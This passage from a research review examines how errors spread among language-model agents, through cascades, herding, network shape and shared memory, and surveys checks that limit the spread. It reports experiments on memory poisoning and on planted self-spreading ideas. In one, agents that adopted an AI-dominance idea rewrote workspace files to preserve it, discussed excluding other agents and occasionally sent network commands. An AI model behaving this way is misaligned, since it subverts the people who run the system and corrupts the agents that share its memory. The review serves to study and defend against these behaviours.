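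This may be weaker evidence that peers correct errors than it looks, because the main runs seem to have always put GPT-5.3 first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. To six decimal places, LLaMA's average score equals the average for the third position, and GPT-5.3's equals the average for the first. LLaMA might write lower-scoring answers in any position.

In a smaller comparison of all six orders, GPT-5.3's score improved from about 0.42 when it went first to 0.33 when it went last, so reading the other models' answers probably did help it. But some of that gain would have come from revision alone, since a model that revised its own draft without any peers improved from 0.42 to 0.37. If that model was GPT-5.3, as its starting score suggests, slightly more than half of the gain would have happened without peers.

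Jamshidi and colleagues warn that correction lowers factual accuracy, which fell from 78.9% to 76.9% along the three-agent chains. The order of the models may explain this drop too. When GPT-5.3 went last, accuracy was about 79%, the same as when it worked alone. Deletion is still a concern, since an agent can improve its hallucination score just by leaving out anything doubtful, including true details.

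The paper also describes chains with planted errors and chains of five and seven agents, but gives no separate results for either, so it doesn't show whether errors level off in longer chains, as they do in the simple model.

### Information cascades

A group can also settle on a mistake even when every member reasons well. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, modeled people who decide one after another and can see what earlier people chose. Looking at those choices makes sense, because the earlier people may know something. But Banerjee proved that people end up following one another and neglecting their own information, which makes the group's decisions worse. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch published a similar theory the same year and called the effect an informational cascade.

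Suppose there are two options, equally likely to be right. Each agent gets a private signal that points to the right option 70% of the time. It sees earlier agents' choices but not their signals, picks the option more likely to be right, and flips a coin if both are equally likely.

1. The first agent follows its own signal.
2. The second agent makes the same choice if its signal agrees. If its signal disagrees, the evidence is balanced and it flips a coin.
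3. If the first two chose the same option, the third agent should choose it as well, even if its own signal disagrees. The first choice cancels out the third agent's signal, and the second choice tips the balance.
4. The third agent's choice therefore reveals nothing about its signal. The fourth agent is in the same position as the third, and so is every agent after it.

If the first two agents choose differently, their choices cancel out and the process starts again. Both choose the wrong option with probability

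$$0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.195,$$

and both choose the right one with probability 0.595. The share of cascades that settle on the wrong option is then

$$\frac{0.195}{0.195 + 0.595} \approx 0.25.$$

If eleven agents followed their own signals and took a vote, the majority would be wrong only about 8% of the time. Adding more agents makes the vote more accurate but doesn't improve the cascade, because a thousand matching choices contain no more evidence than the first two.

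Small changes to the rules make a large difference to how often cascades go wrong. In *Social Learning of Ranking* (2026), agents trust their own signal when the evidence is balanced. A cascade then needs two matching signals in a row from a balanced start, and the share that go wrong falls to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%. A little new public information can also overturn behaviour that everyone had adopted, according to Ohio State University's lecture notes on the paper by Bikhchandani and colleagues. In the example, one more signal against the popular option, if public, would be enough to make the next agent follow its own signal again. An agent can therefore stop a cascade by posting a test result, however many agents have already agreed.

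Language-model agents fit these assumptions best when they act in turn and see only earlier answers or vote counts. If they also send their evidence, later agents can use it, so cascades should be less likely. Agents can often check a source again, which gives them a fresh signal. In a debate, agents answer once before reading each other's answers, but debating agents have still become unanimous on wrong answers.

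Copies of one model also tend to share mistakes, so even a vote of eleven copies would be wrong more than 8% of the time. The theory also assumes rational agents, which would ignore the fourth matching choice in a cascade, but small models often gave up correct answers just because the prompt repeated a wrong one.

### Herding in large groups of agents

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested directly for cascades in 13 models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs and some could see how often others had downloaded each one. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, 1,440 agents chose without any information about the others. Another 16 groups, each with 720 agents, saw a running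 count of recommendations, and in half of these groups the most recommended songs also came first in the list.

The counts changed the outcome for every model. Groups that began under identical conditions ended up with different favourites, while two random halves of the isolated agents recommended each song almost equally often. Early luck strongly affected which songs became popular. For all 13 models with sorted lists, and for 12 with counts alone, the choices of a group's first 30 agents predicted later popularity better than the songs' appeal to isolated agents did.

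In the original experiment, people gradually corrected such accidents. In 15 of 16 groups, popularity moved closer to the songs' independent appeal in the second half of the run. With the language models, popularity did not move consistently in either direction, and the average change was close to zero when the lists were sorted.

More capable models herded less. With sorted lists, a model's score on a general capability index had a correlation of −0.85 with how far its choices departed from independent ones, and GPT-5 came close to the human level. The strongest current models are more capable than any of the 13 models tested, so they would probably herd less on this task. But the models that herded less did not reliably correct themselves either.

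There is no right answer to which song is best, so the experiment shows groups moving away from their independent taste rather than from the truth. The agents also saw only counts and could not give reasons. The comparison with people is loose because the human participants listened to real music and chose how many songs to sample.

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* reports the opposite trend with model size. Small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors. Models with at least 70 billion parameters agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1%. The paper attributes this to cascades in which later agents copy the first agent's decision. But copies of a capable model might agree nearly as often without contact, and agents that share a mistake have no reason to correct it. Distinguishing copying from shared error would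 require a comparison with agents working in isolation.

### The shape of the network

The other June study, Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, planted false claims in networks of six agents. The agents ran on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. They answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds, and in each round they read their neighbours' previous answers. Jamshidi tried three attacks:

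- One compromised agent put false claims into the first round, 2,720 in total.
- Two compromised agents made matching false claims, 2,185 in total.
- The program that checks claims became biased towards accepting false ones, which affected 3,140 claims.

Without an attack, false claims made up less than 2% of the total and did not increase from round to round. Under attack, their share rose from 8.2% to 14.6% with one compromised agent, from 7.1% to 11.2% with two, and from 8.9% to 16.4% with the biased checker. These figures imply growth by factors of about 1.8, 1.6 and 1.8, but elsewhere the paper gives smaller growth factors of 1.28, 1.12 and 1.45 for the same attacks. The paper doesn't report how many of the planted claims the agents later corrected.

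The next table compares three undefended networks under attack. In a ring, agents are linked in a circle. In a scale-free network, a few agents are hubs with many links. The growth factor is the final share of false claims divided by the initial share. The reproduction number, a measure from epidemiology, is an estimate of how many further adoptions each false claim causes. If it is above 1, the claim keeps spreading.

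| Network | False claims (%) | Growth factor | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 9.1 | 1.18 | 0.86 |
| Fully connected | 12.6 | 1.37 | 1.13 |
| Scale-free | 13.9 | 1.45 | 1.21 |

A false claim needs several rounds to travel around a ring, while a hub can pass it to many agents at once. However, the scale-free network had only six agents, and the result presumably depends on whether the compromised agent is a hub. Under attack, the share of false claims was also higher in larger groups (15.7% with twelve agents, compared with 9.4% with three) and in longer discussions (16.1% after ten rounds, compared with 8.2% after one).

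*From Spark to Fire* (2026) gives a formula for when an error takes off. Let $\delta$ be the rate at which an agent drops an error in each round, and $\beta$ the rate at which an error passes along one link. While few agents have the error, it grows if

$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta,$$

where $A$ is the matrix that records which agents are linked and $\rho(A)$ is its largest eigenvalue, a measure of how well connected the network is. For six agents, $\rho(A)$ is 2 in a ring, about 2.2 in a star (one hub linked to five others) and 5 in a fully connected network. Take $\delta = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.06$. The left side is then 0.12 in the ring, 0.13 in the star and 0.30 in the fully connected network. The same agents would get rid of an error in the first two networks and spread it in the third.

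By this formula, a star should be only slightly riskier than a ring. But *From Spark to Fire* reports experiments in which errors quickly reached nearly everyone in teams with a hub and built up more slowly in decentralized teams. Agents may trust a coordinator more than a peer, which would make $\beta$ larger in a star.

The formula also models an error as a disease that spreads between neighbours, and it leaves out any correction by neighbours who have the right answer. In a real network, an agent with more links reads more right answers as well as more wrong ones. Extra links should therefore help when the right answer is easy to recognise, and do harm when a false claim is just as convincing.

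### Team structure and checking

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, including web research, financial analysis and software repair. They tested 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark, and gave teams and single agents matched computing budgets. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. A centralized team has a coordinator that assigns work and checks the results. In a decentralized team, the agents debate with each other. A hybrid team has a coordinator and also debates.

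The table gives average success, the failure rate relative to a single agent (calculated from the success rates), and what the researchers call trace-level error amplification.

| Team | Success (%) | Relative failure rate | Trace-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0 | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 47.7 | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2 | 1.03 | 5.1 |
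| Centralized | 46.3 | 1.01 | 4.4 |

The last column estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the text in the agents' logs. It does not mean that independent teams make 17 times as many mistakes as single agents; they failed only 1.18 times as often. Agents in independent teams exchange no messages, so none of their errors can have come from a peer. Once Kim, Gu and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, the amplification figure by itself did not predict performance.

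A theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) also shows why 17.2 can't be a ratio of failure rates. Suppose $n$ agents each do a different part of a job, each part goes wrong with probability $p$, and one wrong part ruins the whole. If nobody checks the parts, the job fails with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n \leq np,$$

so a team can fail at most $n$ times as often as one agent. The teams in the main tests had no more than four agents. With $n = 4$ and $p = 0.05$, the job fails 18.5% of the time, or 3.7 times as often as one part. If a coordinator found and fixed three quarters of the errors, it would fail 4.9% of the time, about as often as a single part.

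Kim, Gu and colleagues also provide some of the better evidence that agents correct one another. Teams that checked one another's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents on average, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis, where numbers are easy to compare. Teams whose agents worked independently made 4.6% more errors than single agents. Checking helped most when an agent forgot something that it or another agent had already established. The rate of these omissions was 16 to 25% for single agents, 11.2% for decentralized teams and 8.3% for centralized ones. Checking helped less with arithmetic, where hybrid teams did worse than single agents because rounding errors passed from one agent to the next.

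Fewer factual errors did not lead to more success on average, probably because the messages used up much of a fixed budget. Results also varied widely by task. In financial analysis, where agents can research separate questions and then compare findings, centralized teams succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 34.9% for single agents. In a Minecraft planning task, where each step depends on the one before, they succeeded 28.2% of the time, compared with 56.8% for single agents.

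These results and the finding that errors spread fastest through hubs can both be true, because a coordinator can either stop errors or spread them. If it compares the reports it receives, it can catch a worker's mistake before anyone else reads it. If it only forwards them, or makes the mistake itself, every worker gets the error in the next message.

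## False lessons and self-spreading ideas in lasting memory

A false statement may do no further harm after a conversation ends unless an agent stores it. The program can then copy the statement into another agent's context months later, and that agent can't ask the author where it came from. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of systems with lasting memory, warns that errors can spread through a shared store faster than checks on individual agents can contain them, because every agent trusts the store.

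### What storage does to a mistake

*MemDoctor* (2026) traced stored errors by altering facts in the memory of an agent running on Qwen3-VL-30B. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of the altered facts were still in memory. The altered facts raised the rate of wrong answers by 43 percentage points, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the altered record. The increase was 68 points when the memory had no other evidence on the question, but 10 points when other records or images supported the right answer. A false record therefore does the most harm when it is the only one on its subject, as a lesson that one agent has just learned often is.

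Storage also tends to separate a claim from its evidence. Suppose an agent notes that two uploads failed, both with files over a gigabyte. A model condensing the note may write "Split large files before uploading", and later readers can't see that the advice rests on two failures. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) compared memories with the interactions that preceded them and found that about a fifth lacked support, even after a wider search of that history. *Rosetta Memory* (2026) presents a system that rewrites one model's memories for another, and warns that rewriting may make a false claim sound more authoritative. A lesson can also become false without being edited. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) describes stores in which every record is accurate, but the reasons behind a stored verdict have since been invalidated elsewhere.

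Storing a mistake doesn't always strengthen it. Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, exposed 13 models to groups of agents without assigned roles that all argued for the same wrong answer. Each model then answered either immediately or in a new conversation with only a summary of the discussion. GPT-5 abandoned 27.4% of its originally correct answers when it answered immediately, but only 3.0% when it had the summary. The figure also fell for 11 other models, usually by much less (from 67.0% to 47.7% for Qwen3-235B), and rose from 61.7% to 85.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. In 11 of the 13 models, at least 70% of the group's effect survived in the summary. The paper also tested groups with assigned roles, but the error rates it reports for them after storage are inconsistent with its rates of abandoned answers.

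### Three records and one source

A hypothetical team of agents shares a memory. Agent A's upload fails because the network drops, but A blames the spaces in the file name and stores the lesson "Remove spaces from file names before uploading". Agent B reads this, renames its file, uploads it successfully and stores "Uploads work once the spaces are gone". Agent C reads both records and adds "File names must never contain spaces". Agent D then searches the memory and finds records from three agents that agree.

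B never tried a name with spaces, so its success only looks like a test of the lesson. (Mirtaheri and colleagues found that agents with retained experience sometimes skip checks.) A memory like XferAgent's would make this worse by listing three contributors, which improves the lesson's ranking, and by crediting the lesson with B's success.

Suppose that D starts with even odds and that each agent's lesson, if independent, is right 65% of the time. If D treats its three supporters as independent, each one multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. The odds become about 6.4 to 1, which makes D 86% confident. But B and C added no evidence, so D should be only 65% confident.

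Real cases often fall between these extremes, because an agent that reads a lesson may also make observations of its own. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated how strongly three agreeing reports from one source should count as evidence when each is right 65% of the time. The last column below converts their results into D's confidence.

| Correlation between the reports' errors | Worth in independent reports | Confidence from even odds |
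|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 65% |

To tell which row applies, D needs to know how each record came about, not just how many contributors there were. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) calls D's mistake "false corroboration" and proposes tracing every record back to its original sources. Two records count as independent only if they share no source. All three lessons here trace back to A's failed upload, so they count as one.

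This cautious rule can waste evidence. If B had also uploaded a file with spaces in its name, that would have been a real test, but the rule would still give B's record no weight because it shares a source with A's. Shao and colleagues measured how such caution affects accuracy by telling models to count each source once. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases where reports from the same source had independent errors. Their answers had been almost exactly right without the instruction, which moved them about 21 percentage points (root mean square) away from the correct probability. Claude Haiku 5.5 did worse with the instruction when the errors were independent and better when the reports were exact copies. The prompts in these tests stated how closely the reports depended on one another, which a shared memory would rarely record.

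Wording is a poor substitute for a record of which source copied which. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) studied news reports and found that tools for measuring similarity of meaning rated independent reports of an event nearly as close to the original as rewrites of it. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in teams of six agents that shared a store for six rounds. Another agent then answered a question using only the store. One rule admitted a claim only if it had two supporters after the program merged near-identical texts. This rule stopped word-for-word copies of a false claim, but when the copies were reworded, the answering agent adopted the claim in 68% of runs. The rule stopped both kinds of copies when the researchers gave it the true record of which source had copied which.

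Even with perfect information about copying, the same rule admitted a false claim in 95% of runs when a separate source repeated the error. Tracking where claims came from corrects the count of supporters, but it doesn't show that they are right. Agents that run on the same model also share mistakes without copying one another, and Kawada and Kellis warn that sharing documents or tools can also make their evidence less independent.

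*When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) compared ways of counting support for a lesson, using simulated records that included copied, outdated and misapplied lessons. When a program stored whatever agents repeated often enough, 59.7% of the lessons it stored were unsafe to keep. Counting distinct sources gave 62.5%, because it rejected half of the good lessons and still let in many bad ones. Grouping records by shared prompts, tools and earlier events reduced the figure to 4.0%. On 120 candidate lessons from real projects, the figures were 44.2%, 40.0% and 3.2% respectively, although the last method stored only 31 and sent most of the rest to people for review.

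### Agents that repeat flawed records

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, gave agents a memory of past tasks and outputs, and retrieved the stored tasks most similar to each new one, with their outputs, as examples. One agent wrote code to search hospital records, another predicted a car's path, and a third identified attacks on networked devices. Most tests used GPT-4o-mini. When a stored task closely resembled the new one, the agent's output usually resembled the stored output, so it copied errors as well as successes. The table shows each agent's success rate, in percent.

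| Contents of the memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial examples only | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Every attempt added | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Attempts that a model approved | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Attempts that matched the known answer | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

Adding every attempt was worse than adding nothing for two of the agents, and made almost no difference for the third. To isolate the effect of the stored errors, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving agent with the same retrieved tasks but replaced the stored outputs with correct ones. The correct outputs helped increasingly over time when the memory contained every attempt, or those that a model had approved. When it contained only attempts that matched the known answer, the benefit disappeared after about 2,000 tasks. This is good evidence that errors in memory cause later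 errors, although each agent read only its own past.

A mistake can also survive the deletion of the record that contained it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle termed error reproduction. A faulty rule guides an agent's next attempt, the log records the resulting actions, and a model uses the log to write a new rule with the same fault. Deleting the first rule leaves the log and the new rule in place.

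One experiment compared agents that stored their rules with agents that wrote fresh guidance from past logs for each task and then discarded it. Llama-4-Scout succeeded on 54.7% of household tasks when it discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it stored rules. On online shopping tasks, the figures were 46.3% and 34.0%. The stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next gained only 3.3 points on household tasks and 6.7 on shopping tasks from discarding the guidance. These results show that stored rules can do harm, but they don't show that the harm comes from rules reproducing themselves, since a stored rule may suit later tasks less well than fresh advice. The direct evidence for reproduction is an association between earlier and later rules.

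Whether a store recovers from errors may depend on how many it already contains. Suppose it has $n$ records, a share $f$ of them false, and the agent's next record is false with probability $g$. The expected new share is

$$\frac{nf + g}{n + 1},$$

which is higher than $f$ whenever $g$ is. In Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, an agent kept adding its answers to a store that it also read from, and nothing ever left the store. The more false records the agent retrieved, the more likely it was to write another. Of 220 runs that began with 90% false records, 173 ended almost entirely false, 39 ended nearly clean, and only 8 ended in between. A check that admitted new records only if they were consistent with the old ones made matters worse, because it favoured the false majority.

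The main runs used invented facts, so the models couldn't check the stored records against what they already knew. With real facts, when every retrieved record was false, the models copied the false claim 71% of the time for the least familiar third of facts and 41% for the most familiar third. The program also drew records at random, and switching to similarity search changed the share of runs that ended almost entirely false by 50 percentage points. The pull towards extremes is plausible for many systems, but these rates won't carry over to them.

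In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the agent read records it hadn't written. When the store contained one false claim and no true one on the same question, the agent repeated the false claim in 97 to 99% of cases, even when it ran on Claude Opus 5. It had no other source to consult, so the result shows that it accepted the claim, but not that it would have ignored a chance to check it.

A true record beside the false one helped a lot, and it helped stronger models more. With both records present, Claude Opus 5 mentioned the false value in 16% of cases, compared with 33 to 60% for three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. But the protection weakened as false records accumulated. With one false record and one true one, 15% of answers gave only the false value, and this rose to 42% with three or more false records. The 42% figure comes from at most 32 cases, but it is what one would expect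 from agents that count supporters as D does.

Agents don't always behave like B and C, however. Claude agents put forward 8.3 claims per run when they could read the shared store and 2.2 when they couldn't, but the number of false claims stayed at about 0.5, so reading the store didn't make them repeat its errors more often. Llama-3.1-8B agents put forward more than seven false claims per run, mostly restatements without a source. The chain of copies in the thought experiment may therefore be common among weak models and fairly rare among strong ones.

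### Ideas that lead their hosts to pass them on

Agents usually pass on a false lesson because it looks useful for the task. Some ideas spread differently, by leading the agents that adopt them to recruit others. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied such ideas in teams of six coding agents that shared a workspace, took tasks from a common list and could message one another. The researchers gave one agent an idea and the goal of spreading it, and this agent could only send messages. The other five started with ordinary coding instructions and private memory files.

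Each agent had 30 turns. The five ordinary agents then learned that their context was about to be wiped, and could write in their memory files one last time. A language model scored each file from 0 to 3 for how strongly it promoted the idea, and only a score of 3 counted as infection. This strict test excludes agents that merely discussed the idea, and it could miss an agent that acted on the idea without writing it down.

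Two of the ideas, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, were mostly harmless. The other two were the dominance of one country over others and of AI over people. The harmless ideas generally spread on every model in the study, though agents running on DeepSeek V3.2 didn't record the AI welfare idea, apparently because they were less able to use their memory. The AI dominance idea spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5.

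The most dangerous actions were rare, even where harmful ideas spread. Gemini agents that had adopted the idea of AI dominance sent network commands to advance it in 1 of 20 trials. They more often changed workspace files so that the idea would persist, and they commonly discussed converting or excluding agents that hadn't adopted it.

The idea's spread also depended on which agents could message each other. When the seeded agent could message everyone, it could do much of the spreading itself. In another arrangement, it could message only one agent, which could message the rest. The idea usually didn't get past that middle agent, so few agents adopted it. The seed texts suited the fully connected teams, so the comparison may exaggerate how much a sparse network protects against spread.

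### What survives when the context is wiped

Papadopoulos and colleagues separately tested whether ideas could spread along a longer chain of agents. An infected agent exchanged messages with a new agent, and the program then wiped the context. If the new agent's files now contained the idea, that agent went on to meet another. Some ideas lasted for ten meetings, but others changed along the way. A message about AI rights lost its claims about rights and kept only a commitment to take each new agent seriously. A message about American dominance became a remark about the software that the agents ran on. The altered versions spread about as well as the originals.

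How often an idea spread depended heavily on where the agent stored it. In tests with texts that asked for a particular action, most infected agents wrote the text into an instruction file that the program loaded at every start. These agents infected the next agent in 55% of meetings. Agents that stored the text in other files did so in only 17%, mostly because they never brought it up.

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested the short warning in these paired meetings, but didn't report testing it in the six-agent teams. The warning was a paragraph about self-spreading patterns of thought, added to the new agent's standing instructions. It stopped almost all spread, and it still worked when the researchers looked for texts that could overcome it. Some warned agents persuaded the infected agent to remove the idea from its files.

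Agents with a task were also less likely to pass an idea on, mostly because the task distracted them. More capable models weren't always more resistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune and Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant. But GPT-5.4, which had resisted AI dominance in the team, was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5 to texts that included a request to act.

### How serious the risk is

Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited. Texts that spread well are hard to produce and often fail on other models. An attacker who controls one agent in a team may already have access to the shared machine, and so not need to persuade the other agents. The researchers found no sign of very successful spread on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. On a local copy of it, ideas failed to spread through posts alone, partly because unrelated posts diluted them.

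The paper also raises a more worrying possibility. If an infected agent passes an idea on with probability $p$ at each meeting, the idea tends to spread when infected agents meet more than $1/p$ others. Two meetings are enough at 55%, and six at 17%. An agent that works in a large organisation for months could meet far more than six others, so an idea could spread even if each meeting is unlikely to pass it on. Companies may also give sensitive permissions to specialised agents that outsiders can reach only through other agents, which would give an attacker a reason to use an idea that spreads. The idea could be hard to remove, because a few agents that kept it could reinfect the others.

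This calculation assumes that the probability stays the same outside the experiment, where it would probably be lower. Most of the agents in the paired meetings had no work to do and almost nothing else in memory, and they had up to ten turns to talk to a stranger. For now, the limited reading fits the evidence better, but that evidence comes from small groups and short runs. Nobody knows whether one paragraph of warning would keep working for months among agents that can rewrite their own instructions.

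### Mistakes, spreading ideas and attacks

A's false lesson was an honest mistake, and an agent that tested such a lesson properly would have a reason to drop it. Testing may not stop a self-spreading idea, which need not be false. The whale idea was a problem because it diverted the agents from their assigned project to writing code for translating whale calls.

Researchers call it memory poisoning when someone deliberately places text where agents will store it, hoping that they will act on it later. The person's intent makes it an attack. The text may look like an ordinary lesson or be an idea that spreads itself. Papadopoulos and colleagues acted as the attackers in their own experiments, and they leave open whether such ideas would arise naturally. *MemDoctor* and the shared-store experiment also used planted errors, so they show what happens to a false record once it exists, but not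 how often agents create one.

A sound lesson can also become unsafe when agents reuse it more widely, or treat it with more authority, than its origin justified, as Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey that draws on 683 papers. For example, advice to skip a slow confirmation step on a test server could do damage if agents treated it as a general rule.

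The survey also notes that recovery is harder than attack, because an attacker needs only one route to work, while a repair has to reach every record that could bring the influence back, including lessons that other agents derived from the original. The survey found very little research on whether such repairs succeed once the agents start learning again.

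## Checks that limit the spread of mistakes

An agent that accepts everything its peers send picks up their errors along with their knowledge, while one that ignores them gets neither. A check on messages or stored lessons should therefore be judged by how much good information it blocks as well as by how many mistakes it stops.

### When a check is worth having

A check is useful if it rejects a larger share of false messages than of true ones. For example, a useful check might reject 80% of false messages and 20% of true ones.

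| False messages received | False messages blocked | True messages lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 19 |
| 20 | 16 | 16 |
| 50 | 40 | 10 |

The check is equally accurate in every row, but it is useful only when more than 20% of the messages are false, assuming that a false message does as much harm as a true one does good. If a false message does five times as much harm, the check is barely worth having even in the first row (4 × 5 = 20, against 19).

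Jamshidi tested a defence that gives unreliable agents less weight, verifies claims and temporarily isolates the worst agents. When the program that checks claims was biased, the defence reduced false claims from 14.5% to 9.4%. Without an attack, it reduced them only from 0.6% to 0.4%.

### Judging one's own changes of mind

Ideally, a check would let agents change their answers and cancel only the changes that make them worse. *One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) explains why this is hard. A change is harmful exactly when the first answer was right, so identifying harmful changes requires knowing whether that answer was right. A filter that relies on the agent's own confidence or internal states is therefore limited by how well those signals indicate whether the agent was right.

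Hu showed models of 7 to 9 billion parameters how a group of peers had answered multiple-choice questions. The peers' answers always differed from the model's own. A filter that caught about 95% of harmful answer changes also blocked most of the beneficial ones, and it did no better than the model's confidence alone. A classifier applied to the model's explanations for changing its answers did no better than chance. Models of up to 72 billion parameters were no better than a 7-billion-parameter model at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones.

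The peers in this experiment gave no reasons, so the models had nothing to check. An agent that reworks the problem or runs code gets new evidence about who is right. Reasoning before answering helped Hussain and Nielbo's models in this way, but in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, step-by-step reasoning reduced both harmful and beneficial changes of answer, partly because models returned to their first answers. Reasoning therefore helps only when it gives the agent new information, and the same is true of most of the checks below.

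### Independent answers before any exchange

The earliest check is to have each agent write and save its own answer before it reads anyone else's. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) examined 82 cases in which a message led an agent to change a right answer to a wrong one. In 77 of them, the agent adopted the specific wrong answer in the message. Comparing an agent's saved answer with its later one reveals this kind of replacement.

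Having agents answer before they read one another's answers also preserves disagreement, which can protect other agents. In Hu's experiments, models abandoned right answers about 2.2 times as often when their peers were unanimously wrong as when the peers disagreed. If agents read one another's answers too early, they may become unanimous when they otherwise would not have.

Having each agent save its own answer before discussion requires one extra response per agent and blocks no information, since the agents can still talk afterward. But it doesn't help if all the agents independently make the same mistake, or if nobody uses the saved answers. Hu's agents answered alone first on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, but groups that began mostly wrong still reached the right answer at most 32% of the time. On questions where a minority began with the right answer, the majority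 outvoted it in 71 to 100% of cases.

### Tests before a lesson is stored

A program can test a lesson by running tasks with and without it. *SEDM*, short for Selective Self-Evolving Distributed Memory, does this before it adds a lesson to a shared store. Liu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *SEDM*, package each attempt with its inputs and summaries of its tool calls, so that the program can replay it without the original environment. They score a lesson as

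$$S = \Delta R - \lambda_L\,\Delta L - \lambda_T\,\Delta T,$$

where $\Delta R$ is the change in reward, $\Delta L$ the change in running time and $\Delta T$ the change in tokens. The weights $\lambda_L$ and $\lambda_T$ set how much time and tokens matter. The store accepts the lesson if $S$ reaches a threshold.

On FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, agents scored 57% without memory, 62% with G-Memory (an existing shared memory), and 64% with lessons that had passed SEDM's test. On HotpotQA, the scores were 34%, 38%, and 37%. Ranking the accepted lessons by measured usefulness added two points on each benchmark.

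These runs tested each lesson on the task it came from, which favours lessons that just repeat the answer. Liu and colleagues later used a stricter test, which replays the three most similar tasks from a separate set, three times with the lesson and three times without. It rejects lessons from failed attempts and lessons that contain the answer to a test task. Lessons that passed this test still didn't help agents answer questions about new long conversations. The agents succeeded 53.9% of the time when they always used the memory and 54.4% without it, a difference of one question out of 193.

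A test this small also often gives the wrong result. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time without a lesson, all runs are independent, and the store accepts any lesson that doesn't lower the number of successes over nine runs. A lesson that cuts the success rate to 40% would still pass 42% of the time, while one that raises it to 60% would fail 25% of the time. More runs would reduce these errors but cost more.

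Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) test lessons more thoroughly in *When Should Agents Remember?* Their method, Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution (FGSE), requires each lesson to include when it applies, what the agent should do differently and what should happen as a result. The program then tests the lesson on 8 tasks where it should help, 16 chosen to expose cases where it misleads, and 16 that the agent already solves. If the lesson helps in some situations but does harm in others, the program can narrow the conditions under which it applies once and retest it.

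FGSE stored 104 of 380 candidate lessons. It rejected another 101 even though they had helped enough on their intended tasks. Those 101 failed on 22.8% of the tasks designed to mislead, compared with 1.3% for the stored lessons. Part of that gap results from the selection itself, because FGSE used these same tests to choose which lessons to store.

Removing the misleading tasks from the procedure provides better evidence. Without them, the share of stored lessons that did harm rose from 3.6% to 10.6%, and success on WebArena, a set of web tasks, fell from 39.8% to 37.4%. So the tests seem to prevent more harm than they cause by rejecting good lessons, although the net change in success doesn't show how many good lessons they rejected. The tests also require a lot of computation, since running 40 tasks with and without a lesson takes 80 runs, and one attempt can produce three lessons.

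Asking a model to review a lesson takes less work than testing it. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) describes a system that stores a lesson only if two reviewers approve it. The system doesn't rerun the lesson, and the paper warns that unanimous approval doesn't guarantee correctness. When Tang and colleagues replaced their tests with a model's judgment, success on WebArena fell to 36.7%, which was lower than when the misleading tasks were left out.

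Adding requirements can also lead the checker to reject good lessons, because each one gives it another chance to be wrong. *Memory Is a Derivation* calls this "accumulated verification noise." If each of five checks wrongly rejects 5% of good lessons, and their errors are independent, about 23% of good lessons will fail at least one check.

### Provenance and auditable belief updates

Testing a lesson shows whether it helped on certain tasks, but not where it came from. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) argues that each shared memory should be traceable to the attempt, user, agent and model that produced it. A record of provenance would have shown that the three lessons about file names all came from a single failed upload.

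In *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues proposed recording every change to what an agent treats as true. They call the things an agent treats as true its beliefs, but don't claim that models have beliefs as people do. The system stores each belief's strength, uncertainty, supporting evidence, source reliability and vulnerability to manipulation.

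When a message arrives, a language model proposes a change and lists the evidence. The program traces the evidence to its original sources, then accepts the change, reduces it, holds it for verification or rejects it. It saves the evidence, the checks and the decision. The largest change it allows in a belief's strength is

$$B = \eta\,Q\,(1-u)(1-r),$$

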